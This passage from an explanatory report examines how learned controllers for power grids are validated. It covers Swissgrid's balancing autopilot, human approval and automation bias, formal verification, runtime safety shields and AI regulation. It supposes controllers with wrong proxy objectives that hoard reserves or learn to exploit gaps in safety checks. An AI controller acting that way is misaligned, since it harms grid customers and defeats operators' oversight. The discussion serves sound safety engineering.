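The last four scores are less informative than they look. The researchers picked two of the three operators because they had done well in the first round, and added a weaker performer to see whether first-round performance mattered. A workload of zero also suggests a quiet session, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress could change the results.

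A bigger gap for validation is that the researchers never gave the operators a poor proposal. The study shows that operators can find and read the tool's suggestions, but not whether they would notice a bad one. Viebahn and colleagues name this as a subject for further tests.

They also recorded that operators sometimes skipped the final step, in which the tool displays the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This is sensible when the shortlist is fixed, and the operators had already looked at the flows. But if an update changed one switch in a familiar strategy, an operator who skipped that step wouldn't see the change.

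### How Swissgrid's Optimizer became an autopilot

Supply and demand never match their schedules exactly, and Swissgrid pays power stations to make up the difference. It can order tertiary energy, which comes in 15-minute blocks and takes about ten minutes to reach full power. Secondary energy covers the remaining imbalance, following an automatic signal every second, and usually costs more. Swissgrid therefore has to decide minutes ahead how much tertiary energy to order.

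The Optimizer reached the control room in May 2024 as a source of advice. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a Swissgrid blog post, recounts that operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Some also asked why a machine should suddenly do better at a job they had done for decades. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025 a joint team then turned the tool into an autopilot that activates the energy itself. (Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap* dates the change to April.)

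Trying to raise the usage rate is an understandable goal for management but a poor way to validate a tool. Each rejected suggestion may have reflected a mistake by the Optimizer or by the operator, and finding out which would have been a useful test. If management wants the highest possible rate, operators have a reason to accept suggestions they doubt.

In Swissgrid's tool, the learned part is the forecast. A machine-learning model predicts the imbalance, and an economic optimisation then chooses the cheapest mix of energy products, according to *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (Swissgrid, 2025), slides for the companies that trade on the Swiss grid. *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026) reports that the forecasts reach up to two hours ahead and that the optimisation now weighs price, system stability and risk.

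Swissgrid hasn't published the formula, but a simplified version shows why this design is easier to review than a trained policy. Suppose tertiary energy costs €100 per MWh and secondary energy €200, and that every MWh ordered unnecessarily costs another €50 to cancel out. If $p$ is the probability that the next MWh will be needed, ordering it is worthwhile when

$$200p-50(1-p)>100,$$

which means when $p$ is above 60%. As with a learned arming level at Jim Bridger, a reviewer can check the rule separately from the model. The model can still supply a wrong probability, but engineers can compare its forecasts with the actual imbalance every quarter of an hour. A policy that went straight from measurements to orders would give them no forecast to compare.

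### Limits and published results

In its results for 2025, Swissgrid (2026) describes one explicit limit on the autopilot, which activates energy automatically "up to a certain threshold". Swissgrid doesn't appear to have said what the threshold is, whether it applies to each order or to a total, or what happens above it, though presumably an operator then decides.

Secondary energy is a second safeguard because it automatically corrects an order that turns out too large or too small. An ordinary mistake by the Optimizer therefore costs money and uses some of the automatic reserve. The mistake becomes dangerous if that reserve is already close to its limit. Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, explains that operators want to keep the reserve free for critical situations.

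In November 2025 Swissgrid reported that the Optimizer carried out 96% of activations. Its average forecast error was 51 MW, compared with 81 MW for the operators, and the projected annual cost fell from €256 million to €198 million. The autopilot used about 26% more of the slower, cheaper products and 28% less secondary energy. Activations that cancelled each other out rose by about 10%, which Swissgrid presents as a trade-off of a riskier but cheaper strategy.

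An average error gives little information about the worst cases, though. A model that is wrong by 46 MW in 99% of cases and by 546 MW in the other 1% also has an average error of 51 MW. An operator concerned about security would want to know the largest errors and the state of the grid when they occurred.

The savings are also hard to estimate. The projection implies €58 million a year, or nearly €39 million for the last eight months of 2025, but Swissgrid put the actual saving for 2025 at about €20 million. The two figures may rest on different assumptions about prices or about what operators would have done without the Optimizer. Secondary activations fell by 22% year on year in the first ten months of 2025, but Swissgrid (2026) attributes this only partly to the Optimizer, because better solar forecasts also helped.

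There seems to be no public account of how Swissgrid tested the autopilot before switching it on. During the year when operators used its output as advice, engineers could have run a form of shadow operation, comparing the tool's orders with the operators' and calculating what each would have cost. Swissgrid may well have done this, but it hasn't published a test protocol, the criteria for going live or a list of the faults it simulated.

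Swissgrid's job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026) calls the company the first European transmission operator to run such a system. It also describes plans to develop interconnected learning and optimisation modules in short cycles. As with the two protection schemes in the 2011 blackout, testing each module alone wouldn't be enough, because a forecasting update could reduce the average error and still make another module order too much.

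### A price rule that changed the grid's behaviour

On 1 January 2026 Switzerland changed how it charges for imbalances. A company whose supply and demand didn't match its schedule used to pay a penalty even if its imbalance helped offset the national one. It now earns money in that case, and traders can deliberately hold an open position of up to 50 MW to try to offset the national imbalance.

This was a problem for a model trained on two years of data from the old system. Suppose it forecasts a shortage of 200 MW and the Optimizer orders 200 MW. If traders expect the same shortage and supply 150 MW, the grid has a surplus of 150 MW that secondary energy has to remove. In November 2025 Swissgrid warned of this kind of overshoot and expected "fundamental challenges" for the Optimizer, because the model couldn't predict how traders would react.

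Large imbalances became much rarer. *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026* (Egli, 2026) includes the Swiss regulator's count of quarter-hours with a deviation above 500 MW, which fell from 531 in 2025 to 13 between 1 January and 7 June 2026. But the remaining imbalance was harder to predict. Loser reports that it changed direction 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7, and its autocorrelation, a measure of how closely each value follows the previous ones, fell from 0.85 to 0.72.

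Swissgrid changed the Optimizer to select the most accurate forecasting model automatically, use models that specialise in recent patterns, and account for uncertainty before ordering energy. These changes are sensible, but the first two could weaken the Optimizer in an emergency. With so few large imbalances in 2026, a model trained on recent data has hardly any examples of them. Older data contain many more, but from a time when traders behaved differently. Overall accuracy would hide this weakness, so engineers would need to score the models separately on large imbalances, including simulated ones in which traders react.

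The Optimizer's inputs also caused problems. It receives the traders' open positions one minute after each quarter-hour, but companies often reported some of their trades late or not at all. According to Egli, from 23 June 2026 data from the power exchange take priority when they conflict with the companies' reports. Loser includes an example in which the open positions made a bad situation worse and the secondary reserve was fully in use, and warns that errors can't be ruled out completely.

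None of this is goal misgeneralization, because the optimisation still has the objective its engineers gave it. A forecast that no longer fits the grid would be a capability failure. A policy trained end to end on the old system might have learned "order energy whenever there is a shortage" instead of "order what the grid will still need", and its engineers would have found it harder to tell goal misgeneralization from a capability failure.

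### How many operators have gone beyond trials

The search for useful switching actions in Britain is "wholly manual", according to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project page from NESO, the country's electricity system operator. In 2025 NESO commissioned a review of what other operators use. The reviewers interviewed nine transmission operators and six suppliers, and studied others through published material.

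According to NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025), current topology tools are confined to test environments or limited control-room support, although 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States have tools that are "partially developed and operational". In most cases a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators, and the tools aren't integrated with the control room's main software. Only a few operators have begun to use machine learning in them.

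None of the tools handles overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. The most mature ones use linear calculations of overloads, as GridOptions does in its first step. Even so, one in North America has saved $100 million. NESO hopes to have a basic tool of its own by March 2028, if it gets the funding, and estimates that moving towards full automation would cost £50 to £100 million.

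The review covers switching, so it doesn't include systems like Swissgrid's. It still suggests that GridOptions is fairly typical in leaving the decision to people, and that an operator who wanted to install a learned switching controller would find few colleagues with experience of running one.

### What human approval can catch

An operator who must approve every action can catch a wrong objective if its effects are visible on the screen. In the two-path example, a display that separately calculated the loading on every path would show that the 950/550 split overloads the remaining parallel circuit. If the display showed only the corridor, the operator would see no problem with the proposal. GridOptions gives its users this kind of loading calculation for each simulated outage, but the results are only as reliable as the grid model and the list of outages.

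Some wrong objectives never produce an obviously bad action. A controller that had learned to hoard reserves, like the agent that collected unnecessary keys, might request 20 MW more than it needed each time, and each request would look reasonably cautious. The pattern would appear only in the records of several hundred decisions, which approvers don't see when they review the next request.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked. Forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but operators have less time to use them. When planning for the day ahead, operators can compare several scenarios. After an unplanned outage, Koster and colleagues expect them to go from detection to action with little chance to reconsider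 the problem. In the proposed design, the operator tells the tool which region to work on, gives it less than five minutes and chooses from the results. This is a design study and does not measure how many errors operators would catch under that time pressure.

Operators may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Suppose a controller makes one proposal every 15 minutes, and its objective is wrong only in an outage that happens twice a year. Between these outages, the operators approve about 17,500 proposals, all of them good. They are very unlikely to examine the next one as carefully as the first.

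Offering several options may help, because the operator has to compare them and can't just click "accept". Viebahn and colleagues argue that GridOptions reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance in this way. That's plausible, but their study didn't test it, and a list of options doesn't protect against a flaw they all share.

The two GridOptions studies are part of AI4REALNET, a European project that includes TenneT and RTE, has a budget of about €4 million and runs until March 2027. Bessa's *AINETUS* describes software from the project that combines reinforcement-learning assistants, an interface where operators can adopt their suggestions, and a module that predicts when an agent will fail. With good failure warnings, operators would know which proposals to check more closely. However, the alarms in RTE's 2021 contest often came too late, so operators would need to test the warnings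 on outages the agent hasn't trained on.

Operators could measure how well they catch mistakes by planting bad proposals among many good ones in a training simulator, during busy shifts. A single round wouldn't show much, because even if each of TenneT's eight operators received one bad proposal and rejected it, the true rate of missed proposals could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The exercise would have to continue for as long as the tool is in use, because habits take time to form.

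Swissgrid has largely stopped approving decisions in advance. According to Steiner, its operators keep an overview and regularly check the results afterwards. This is defensible for balancing energy, because the automatic reserve can correct a moderate mistake within minutes. But operators now make few of these decisions themselves, so they may be out of practice if the autopilot fails on a difficult day. Reviewing decisions afterwards would be much riskier for a switching controller, because an overloaded line can trip before anyone reviews the action that overloaded it.

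## Proofs about neural networks and checks on their actions

Some decisions must be made too quickly for human review, and reviewers can miss a bad action even when they have time. Two technical safeguards don't depend on human attention. Formal verification proves mathematically, before a neural network enters service, that its outputs stay within set limits for every input in a given range. An action check uses a separate calculation to test each action the controller proposes in service, and can block those that fail.

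### Turning a network into inequalities

Engineers can test only a tiny sample of the possible patterns of generation and demand, but a proof can cover every pattern in a range.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced such proofs to power systems. Their networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $h=\max(z,0)$, so it is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of $z$. Once every unit's on/off state is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis represent the on/off state by a variable $r$ that must be 0 or 1, and describe the unit by four inequalities:

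$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le z-z_{\min}(1-r),\qquad h\le z_{\max}\,r.$$

Here $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are bounds on $z$. If $r=0$, the first and last inequalities force $h$ to be zero. If $r=1$, the middle two force $h$ to equal $z$. Writing every unit this way turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. The software searches for the input that breaks a limit by the largest amount. If the largest violation is zero, the limit holds for every input in the range.

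### A proof with two units

Suppose a very small network controls the phase-shifting transformer in the two-path example. Its input $x$ is the power that the corridor would carry with the transformer at neutral. Its output $s$ is the power that the transformer moves to the parallel path:

$$h_1=\max(x-900,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(x-1000,\,0),\qquad s=\tfrac12(h_1+h_2).$$

At $x=1{,}100$ the network moves 150 MW, which gives the usual 950/550 split. An engineer wants to prove that the corridor's flow, $x-s$, stays below 1,000 MW for every $x$ from 800 to 1,100. Two units have four on/off patterns.

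| Units that are on | Range of $x$ | Flow on the corridor | Highest flow (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 to 900 | $x$ | 900 |
| First only | 900 to 1,000 | $x/2+450$ | 950 |
| Both | 1,000 to 1,100 | 950 | 950 |
| Second only | Impossible | – | – |

The corridor therefore never carries more than 950 MW. The parallel path carries $4x/11+s$, which rises with $x$ and reaches at most 550 MW, below its rating of 600 MW. Both limits hold for every input in the range.

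When a parallel circuit trips, $x$ jumps to 1,250, outside that range. The network moves 300 MW and produces the same 950/550 split, which puts 550 MW on a parallel path now rated for only 300 MW. The proof is still correct for the intact grid, but it doesn't cover this case.

Extending the range wouldn't help an engineer who wrote down only the corridor's limit. With both units on, the corridor carries 950 MW whatever $x$ is, so the engineer could prove that the limit holds during the outage too. That would be a valid proof that the network pursues its proxy objective perfectly. An engineer who also wrote down the parallel path's limit would find a 250 MW violation and could calculate that the network overloads the surviving circuit at any transfer above 1,250 MW.

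### Worst cases that sampling missed

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis studied neural networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe. Their network for a 9-bus grid had three layers of 50 units, and a solver running on a laptop took 5.5 seconds on average to find the region around a state where the classification can't change. Setting 80% of the weights to zero cut this to 0.3 seconds and reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point. For a 162-bus grid, with 400 units, the solver found no answer in 50 minutes for the full network but took 22 seconds for the version with fewer weights.

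One of their proofs shows that, starting from the lowest generation and load, the smaller 9-bus network classifies every state as safe until some input has moved by 32.7% of its range. A separate calculation put the true limit at 31.7%, so the proved region includes unsafe states. The proof alone would not have revealed this, because it covers only the network's classifications.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, studied networks that choose generator outputs by approximating optimal power flow, the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost while keeping the grid within its limits. They used a linear approximation of power flow, called DC, and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On a 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in 100,000 samples was 15.6 MW, but the proved worst case was 510.8 MW. Across all the grids, proved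 violations were on average 6.7 times as large as sampled ones. On a 57-bus grid, they proved that no load pattern in the range could overload a line.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the range, so engineers can improve a guarantee by training on a wider range than they intend to use. On three grids, narrowing the range by 8 percentage points at each end reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

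Venzke and colleagues also calculated a network's worst-case regret, the most that its choice could add to generation cost over the best choice for any input. On the 118-bus grid, this was at most 1.6% of the cost at full load, compared with 0.2% in the samples. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) applies this kind of calculation to grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a six-hour limit for each. A low bound on regret would rule out any proxy objective that greatly raises the cost, even if nobody had guessed that proxy. But a network can look cheap by breaking grid limits, so engineers have to prove separately that it stays within them.

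These DC proofs assume that no line is out of service, which is a serious gap for a controller meant to handle outages. Engineers could repeat the proof for each outage. Venzke and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 minutes per neural network to prepare and solve the problems for generator and line limits. At that speed, one laptop would take about four days to check the 1,276 combinations of up to two outages on a 50-line grid. That is practical for a small neural network, but one that can handle outages would probably be larger.

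### Larger grids and alternating current

The actual equations for alternating current are nonlinear, which makes them hard for exact solvers to handle. Newer tools calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output. These bounds are quick to compute but often loose, so the tools split the problem into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds a way to check many limits together by expressing the largest violation as extra ReLU layers. For two violations $a$ and $b$, this uses the identity $\max(a,b)=a+\max(b-a,0)$.

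The verification tool alpha-beta-CROWN came first in this year's international competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding in computer arithmetic can determine whether a borderline input counts as a violation. Operators could allow for this by proving that a controller meets a slightly stricter limit than they need.

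Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied alpha-beta-CROWN to neural networks that predict the voltage at every bus, from which the other quantities follow. The networks had three layers of up to 250 units, and the grids had up to 793 buses. Some networks were trained normally and others with a penalty on the worst violation that a quick calculation couldn't rule out. The table compares the largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases with the proved upper bound, both as fractions of nominal voltage.

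| Grid | Normal training: tests | Normal training: proved bound | With penalty: tests | With penalty: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound. A bound of 53 times nominal voltage mostly reflects how loose the calculation is. The penalty made the bounds far tighter, and Giraud and colleagues used it to prove that no line would be overloaded on the 57-bus grid. But a voltage bound of 0.35 is still several times the width of a normal voltage band, so the voltage proof couldn't support an approval.

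The predicted voltages also don't quite fit the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the demand they implied at individual buses was on average an 84.9% match for the real active demand, down from 89.5% without the penalty. A proof about those voltages is therefore partly about a grid state that won't occur.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, searched for harm to customers instead. Their network switches off lines to reduce wildfire risk. An optimiser looks for the inputs that lead to the most disconnected load, assuming operators then adjust generation as well as they can. For a 118-bus grid and a network with almost 10 million parameters, the search took about 30 seconds. In all 12 combinations of grid and network, it found between 1.15 and 3.6 times as much load shedding as the worst of 100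 random samples. This is a good way to find failures, but it can't prove safety, because a worse case may exist.

All these results concern a single decision. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to set up proofs for a controller that acts repeatedly. Engineers can prove, for example, that no action takes the system out of a defined set of safe states. Such a proof still relies on a model of the grid, which may contain errors like those in the transformer models before the 2011 blackout.

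### Blocking an action before it happens

An action check, also called a shield, simulates each proposed action on the current grid and allows it only if the result is acceptable. Otherwise it substitutes a default action, often doing nothing. This doesn't require a proof about the neural network. The best contest agents in Grid2Op also simulate candidate actions, but a shield can block an action.

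Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, measured the effect of a runtime safety shield in Grid2Op. The shield simulated one step ahead and rejected any action predicted to load a line above 98% of its limit. Malik compared three controllers on the 14-substation grid after a forced line outage, in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps.

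| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival but didn't keep lines within their limits, because rejecting an action doesn't remove an existing overload. The second and third controllers both had a shield, so most of the remaining difference probably came from the learned policy. Without an outage, random actions with a shield lasted 102 steps, while the learned policy with a shield lasted 188. On a larger grid, the learned policy also completed all 200 steps without a shield, with a peak loading of 88%, so the shield could add little.

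These figures are only a rough guide. Malik describes the shield inconsistently, saying in one place that it searches for a similar safe action after a veto and in another that it does nothing. The 200 steps also cover less than 17 hours of simulated operation.

The default can matter as much as the check. In the two-path example, a power-flow calculation with the current ratings would reject the 950/550 split after the outage, but doing nothing would leave 1,250 MW on a corridor rated at 1,000 MW. A useful default would cut the transfer to 1,200 MW, so the operator needs a second controller that can handle the outage. If engineers can write one that always works, they may not need the learned controller in that state.

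### Barrier functions and predictive filters

A simple shield accepts any action that stays within the limit at the next step, even if it uses up nearly all the remaining margin. A control barrier function prevents this by restricting how quickly the margin can shrink. If $m_t$ is the margin at step $t$, the rule in its simplest form is

$$m_{t+1}\ge(1-\kappa)\,m_t,$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=0.2$ and a margin of 100 MW, the next margin must be at least 80 MW. If the controller's action would leave only 50 MW, the filter changes the action as little as possible to meet the rule.

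The rule also works when a limit has already been broken. After the circuit outage, the corridor's margin is −250 MW and the parallel path's is 50 MW. With $\kappa=0.2$, the next flows can't exceed 1,200 MW on the corridor and 260 MW on the parallel path. These limits add up to 1,460 MW, so the filter requires the transfer to fall by at least 40 MW. A filter that covered only the corridor would have accepted the 950/550 split.

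Unlike a barrier function in a filter, the barrier that Vu and colleagues put in the reward for load shedding influenced only training, so nothing stopped the finished controller from taking a bad action.

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, built a filter into a controller that regulates frequency on a modified 9-bus grid. They calculated a set of grid states from which some action can always keep the grid inside the set, for every disturbance up to a given size. A formula then restricts the network's output to such actions, without having to solve an optimisation problem in real time. The learned controller cost less to run than a conventional linear one with the same guarantee. It also did better than a learned controller with only penalties for breaking limits. So a filter doesn't have to make a controller worse, at least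 on a grid this small.

Barrier filters for transmission lines are still mostly proposals. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests placing one after the automatic system that adjusts generation, to keep line flows within limits. The calculation is simple in a linear model. For fast frequency control, the filter must estimate how quickly frequency is changing, and measurement noise can distort that estimate.

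A predictive filter looks several steps ahead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a general version that accepts a proposed action only if a safe sequence of actions can follow it, and otherwise modifies the action. On a grid, the filter could check that enough redispatch remains available before allowing a flow to rise. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out that small model errors can make such a filter fail, possibly because it finds no safe sequence. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the filter works.

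### Permitted actions that still do harm

Suppose a controller can also disconnect customers, and the check tests only line loadings. With all circuits in service and 1,500 MW flowing, the controller could disconnect 140 MW of demand in the city. The corridor's flow would fall to 997 MW, and the check would allow the disconnection, although the transformer could have solved the problem without disconnecting anyone.

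A series of harmless actions can also leave the grid unprepared. Suppose fast generators near the city have 300 MW to spare, exactly what the operator needs to cut the transfer to 1,200 MW if a circuit trips. Demand in the city rises by 50 MW an hour. Each hour, the controller raises the fast generators' output instead of starting a slower power station, and the flows stay at 950/550. Every action passes the check, but after six hours the reserve is gone. If the circuit then trips, the operator has to disconnect customers using 300 MW.

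Engineers can prevent this by requiring 300 MW of reserve after every action, but first they have to realise that the reserve matters. They wouldn't find out by counting vetoes, because there are none in this example. Malik treats frequent vetoes as a sign of a poor policy and rare ones as a sign that the policy has learned safe behaviour, so by that measure this policy would look safe.

### Whether constraints make the objective irrelevant

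Malik describes the shield's protection as "independent of policy quality or training distribution". Taken further, this suggests a complete solution to the problem of wrong objectives. If safeguards exclude every harmful outcome, the controller can pursue any objective through the remaining actions, and operators don't need to know which objective it has learned.

The argument is logically valid, and stronger than it may seem, because operators already have rules about line ratings, voltages and outages. These rules are easier to write down than everything operators want from a controller. A check based on them would block the 950/550 split after the circuit outage even if nobody suspected that the controller had learned to protect only the corridor.

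Writing constraints that exclude every harmful outcome is difficult. The engineers who write them can overlook the same outage as the engineers who designed the training. The grid model also limits an action check because it may omit an important line, as two operators' models did before the Balkan blackout.

In some emergencies, every available action breaks a limit. Once the reserve in the previous example is gone, the only options are to overload a path or disconnect customers. A check that forbids both would reject every action, so the two harms have to be ranked. If the controller ranks them, its objective matters most when the constraints no longer protect the grid.

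A controller may also be unusually good at finding a check's mistakes. Suppose the check misses one in 1,000 harmful actions when tested on random ones. That rate doesn't apply to a controller trained with the check in place, because the controller may have learned to prefer actions that pass and still earn a high reward.

The argument works best when engineers tightly cap the controller's actions, as they do with the Jim Bridger scheme. In the two-path example, they could let the transformer move at most 50 MW to the parallel path. After the circuit outage, that path would then carry at most 300 MW, exactly its rating, whatever objective the controller had learned, though something else would still have to relieve the corridor. But with all circuits in service, the same cap would leave the corridor at 1,050 MW, and the operator would pay for about 68 MW of redispatch that the transformer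 could have avoided. The operator could save that money by applying the cap only when a circuit is out, but then the protection would again depend on someone having thought of that outage.

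## What NERC guidance and the EU AI Act ask

Regulators could require owners to look for the outages that their engineers have overlooked. In North America, NERC has so far only offered advice on AI in control rooms. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties on testing and oversight, but many grid tools will probably fall outside them.

### NERC's advice on real-time operations

NERC's November 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, recommends that human operators have the final input on any action an AI system generates. It also distinguishes three roles for these systems. In active control, the system itself acts on the grid. As a co-pilot, it works out actions with an operator, and in decision support, it supplies information or advice.

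Operators can easily have final input when a tool only advises them. This is much harder with active control as fast as PNNL's load shedding, where they could give their input only in advance.

NERC lists alignment verification, which means checking that a system pursues what its operators intend, among the difficulties of using AI. A controller with a proxy objective could fail that check. But the white paper is guidance and does not specify a test. An owner could follow its advice on human input without ever simulating the two-path controller with a parallel circuit out of service.

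Operators' own priorities at the time were mostly advisory too. In late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. The resulting brochure, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* (Marot, Bessa et al., 2024), examines five applications chosen for their maturity and the industry's interest: forecasting renewable output, assessing the grid's dynamic security, handling alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congestion. Only congestion management normally involves choosing how to change the flows on the grid.

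Marot and colleagues also asked five operators and a vendor how machine learning could improve their processes without compromising the strengths of their current systems. Engineers could test for that condition by running a learned controller and the existing procedure on the same outages, and rejecting the controller if it did clearly worse in any of them. The two-path controller might reduce redispatch costs all year and still fail this test on the one outage where it overloads the surviving circuit.

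### American work since the white paper

NERC and FERC have since given much more attention to AI as a consumer of electricity. A FERC order (2026) concerns grid reliability with many large loads such as data centres. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that in November NERC sent FERC its proposals for computational loads.

This work affects learned controllers indirectly. If many data centres switch to backup power at once, the grid suddenly loses a large load. A controller trained on data from before the data-centre boom may never have encountered such an event, so engineers should add it to their simulated outages.

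The guidance closest to grid operations is less formal. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides from the regional reliability body Texas RE, Dziho rates AI as a moderate risk and recommends human review of AI recommendations and fitting AI into NERC's existing standards. Relying on those standards would do little to validate learned controllers if PRC-012-2 turns out not to cover them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, similarly presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations.

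One of Dziho's teaching examples is a model that predicts which buses on a small distribution grid are at risk of voltage problems. It classified 84% of the buses correctly but missed five of the 21 at risk. The limitations Dziho lists include using a single power flow and no contingencies. A good NERC rule based on this would require owners to report a model's results for each type of contingency.

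The Department of Energy has gone further with testing, though mostly for resistance to attacks. In 2024 it named four categories of AI risk to the grid, which according to Utility Dive include unintentional failures of AI models and adversarial attacks on them. Learning the wrong objective is an unintentional failure. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, a platform where utilities can upload their models and measure how easily an attacker could manipulate them or extract data.

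A controller can resist manipulation and still have the wrong objective. Suppose an attacker adds 1% to the corridor flow reported to the two-unit network from the previous section, raising the reading from 1,100 MW to 1,111 MW. The network moves 161 MW instead of 150 MW, which leaves the corridor at 939 MW and the parallel path at 561 MW, both within their ratings. The network passes this test, but it will overload the parallel path as soon as a circuit trips, even if every measurement is genuine. An adversarial search would be more useful here if it varied outages and ratings instead of corrupting measurements, and scored the loading on every path.

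Idaho National Laboratory takes a broader view in AMARANTH, a project on AI safety and resilience in the power industry. Patience Yockey, one of its data scientists, wants tests to find weaknesses in an AI system's design and implementation as well as its data. The laboratory's talk *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a "consequence-driven" framework for using AI on the grid. If engineers start from the worst damage a controller could do, they don't need to guess which objective it has learned.

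### When a controller counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves its duties on risk management, oversight and robustness for "high-risk" systems. The high-risk systems in Annex III include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function.

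Lawyers first expected this category to be wide. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, a briefing for energy executives, explained why energy AI systems are "often" high-risk. The industry wanted a narrower reading, and Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity association, asked the Commission to exclude supportive algorithms. The Commission's draft guidelines largely do so. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, a system is high-risk under this heading only if it meets three conditions:

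- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- That use concerns the management and operation of infrastructure such as the electricity supply.
- The organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

A national transmission operator will probably meet the last two conditions, so the outcome depends on the first. The draft counts a system that controls or limits possible harm, but excludes one that only optimises performance, efficiency or cost. The two-path controller limits harm by keeping lines within their ratings, and it also reduces redispatch costs.

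The electricity examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance don't include a controller that switches equipment or changes generation, and none mentions reinforcement learning or conditions absent from training. The closest comparison is from road traffic, where a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. By analogy, a controller that adjusts the transformer directly should be high-risk.

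The controller's owner would still have a serious argument that the line's physical integrity doesn't depend on the controller, because protective relays disconnect an overloaded line whatever the controller does. The European Commission excludes a demand forecaster partly because other systems handle the core safety functions. But relays can cut power to a whole city even when they prevent damage to every line. A definition based only on equipment damage would miss the main harm a grid controller can cause, although recital 55 justifies the category partly by the disruption that failures bring.

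Recital 55's wording about what the infrastructure needs causes another difficulty. If an operator relied on a learned controller so heavily that the grid couldn't run without it, a literal reader could conclude that the controller was no longer a safety component. A court would probably avoid that absurd conclusion, but the text doesn't rule it out.

### Advice, warnings and forecasts

The examples for advisory tools are hard to reconcile. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only adds information to the operator's decision. The same software could fit either description, so how the supplier words the intended use may determine which rules apply.

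The Commission also excludes a tool that warns the control room of impending outages, reasoning that a false warning creates no outage. It doesn't consider the opposite error, a missing warning, whereas PRC-012-2 covers both types of error. A missing warning was the dangerous error in the Balkan blackout.

Another excluded system forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. The Commission acknowledges that the system's mistakes can affect grid stability but finds no direct link to harm. The system closely resembles the learned part of Swissgrid's Optimizer. Switzerland is outside the EU, but an EU operator with a similar autopilot couldn't rely on the Commission's example so easily, because software would turn the forecast into orders without prior human approval.

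### Risk management, oversight and robustness

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that installed a controller in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet these duties, and it would have a reason to avoid major improvements. It is unclear whether retraining on new outages counts as a significant design change, because retraining can change a controller's behaviour without changing its architecture.

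Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider, normally the organisation that develops the system, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before use, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

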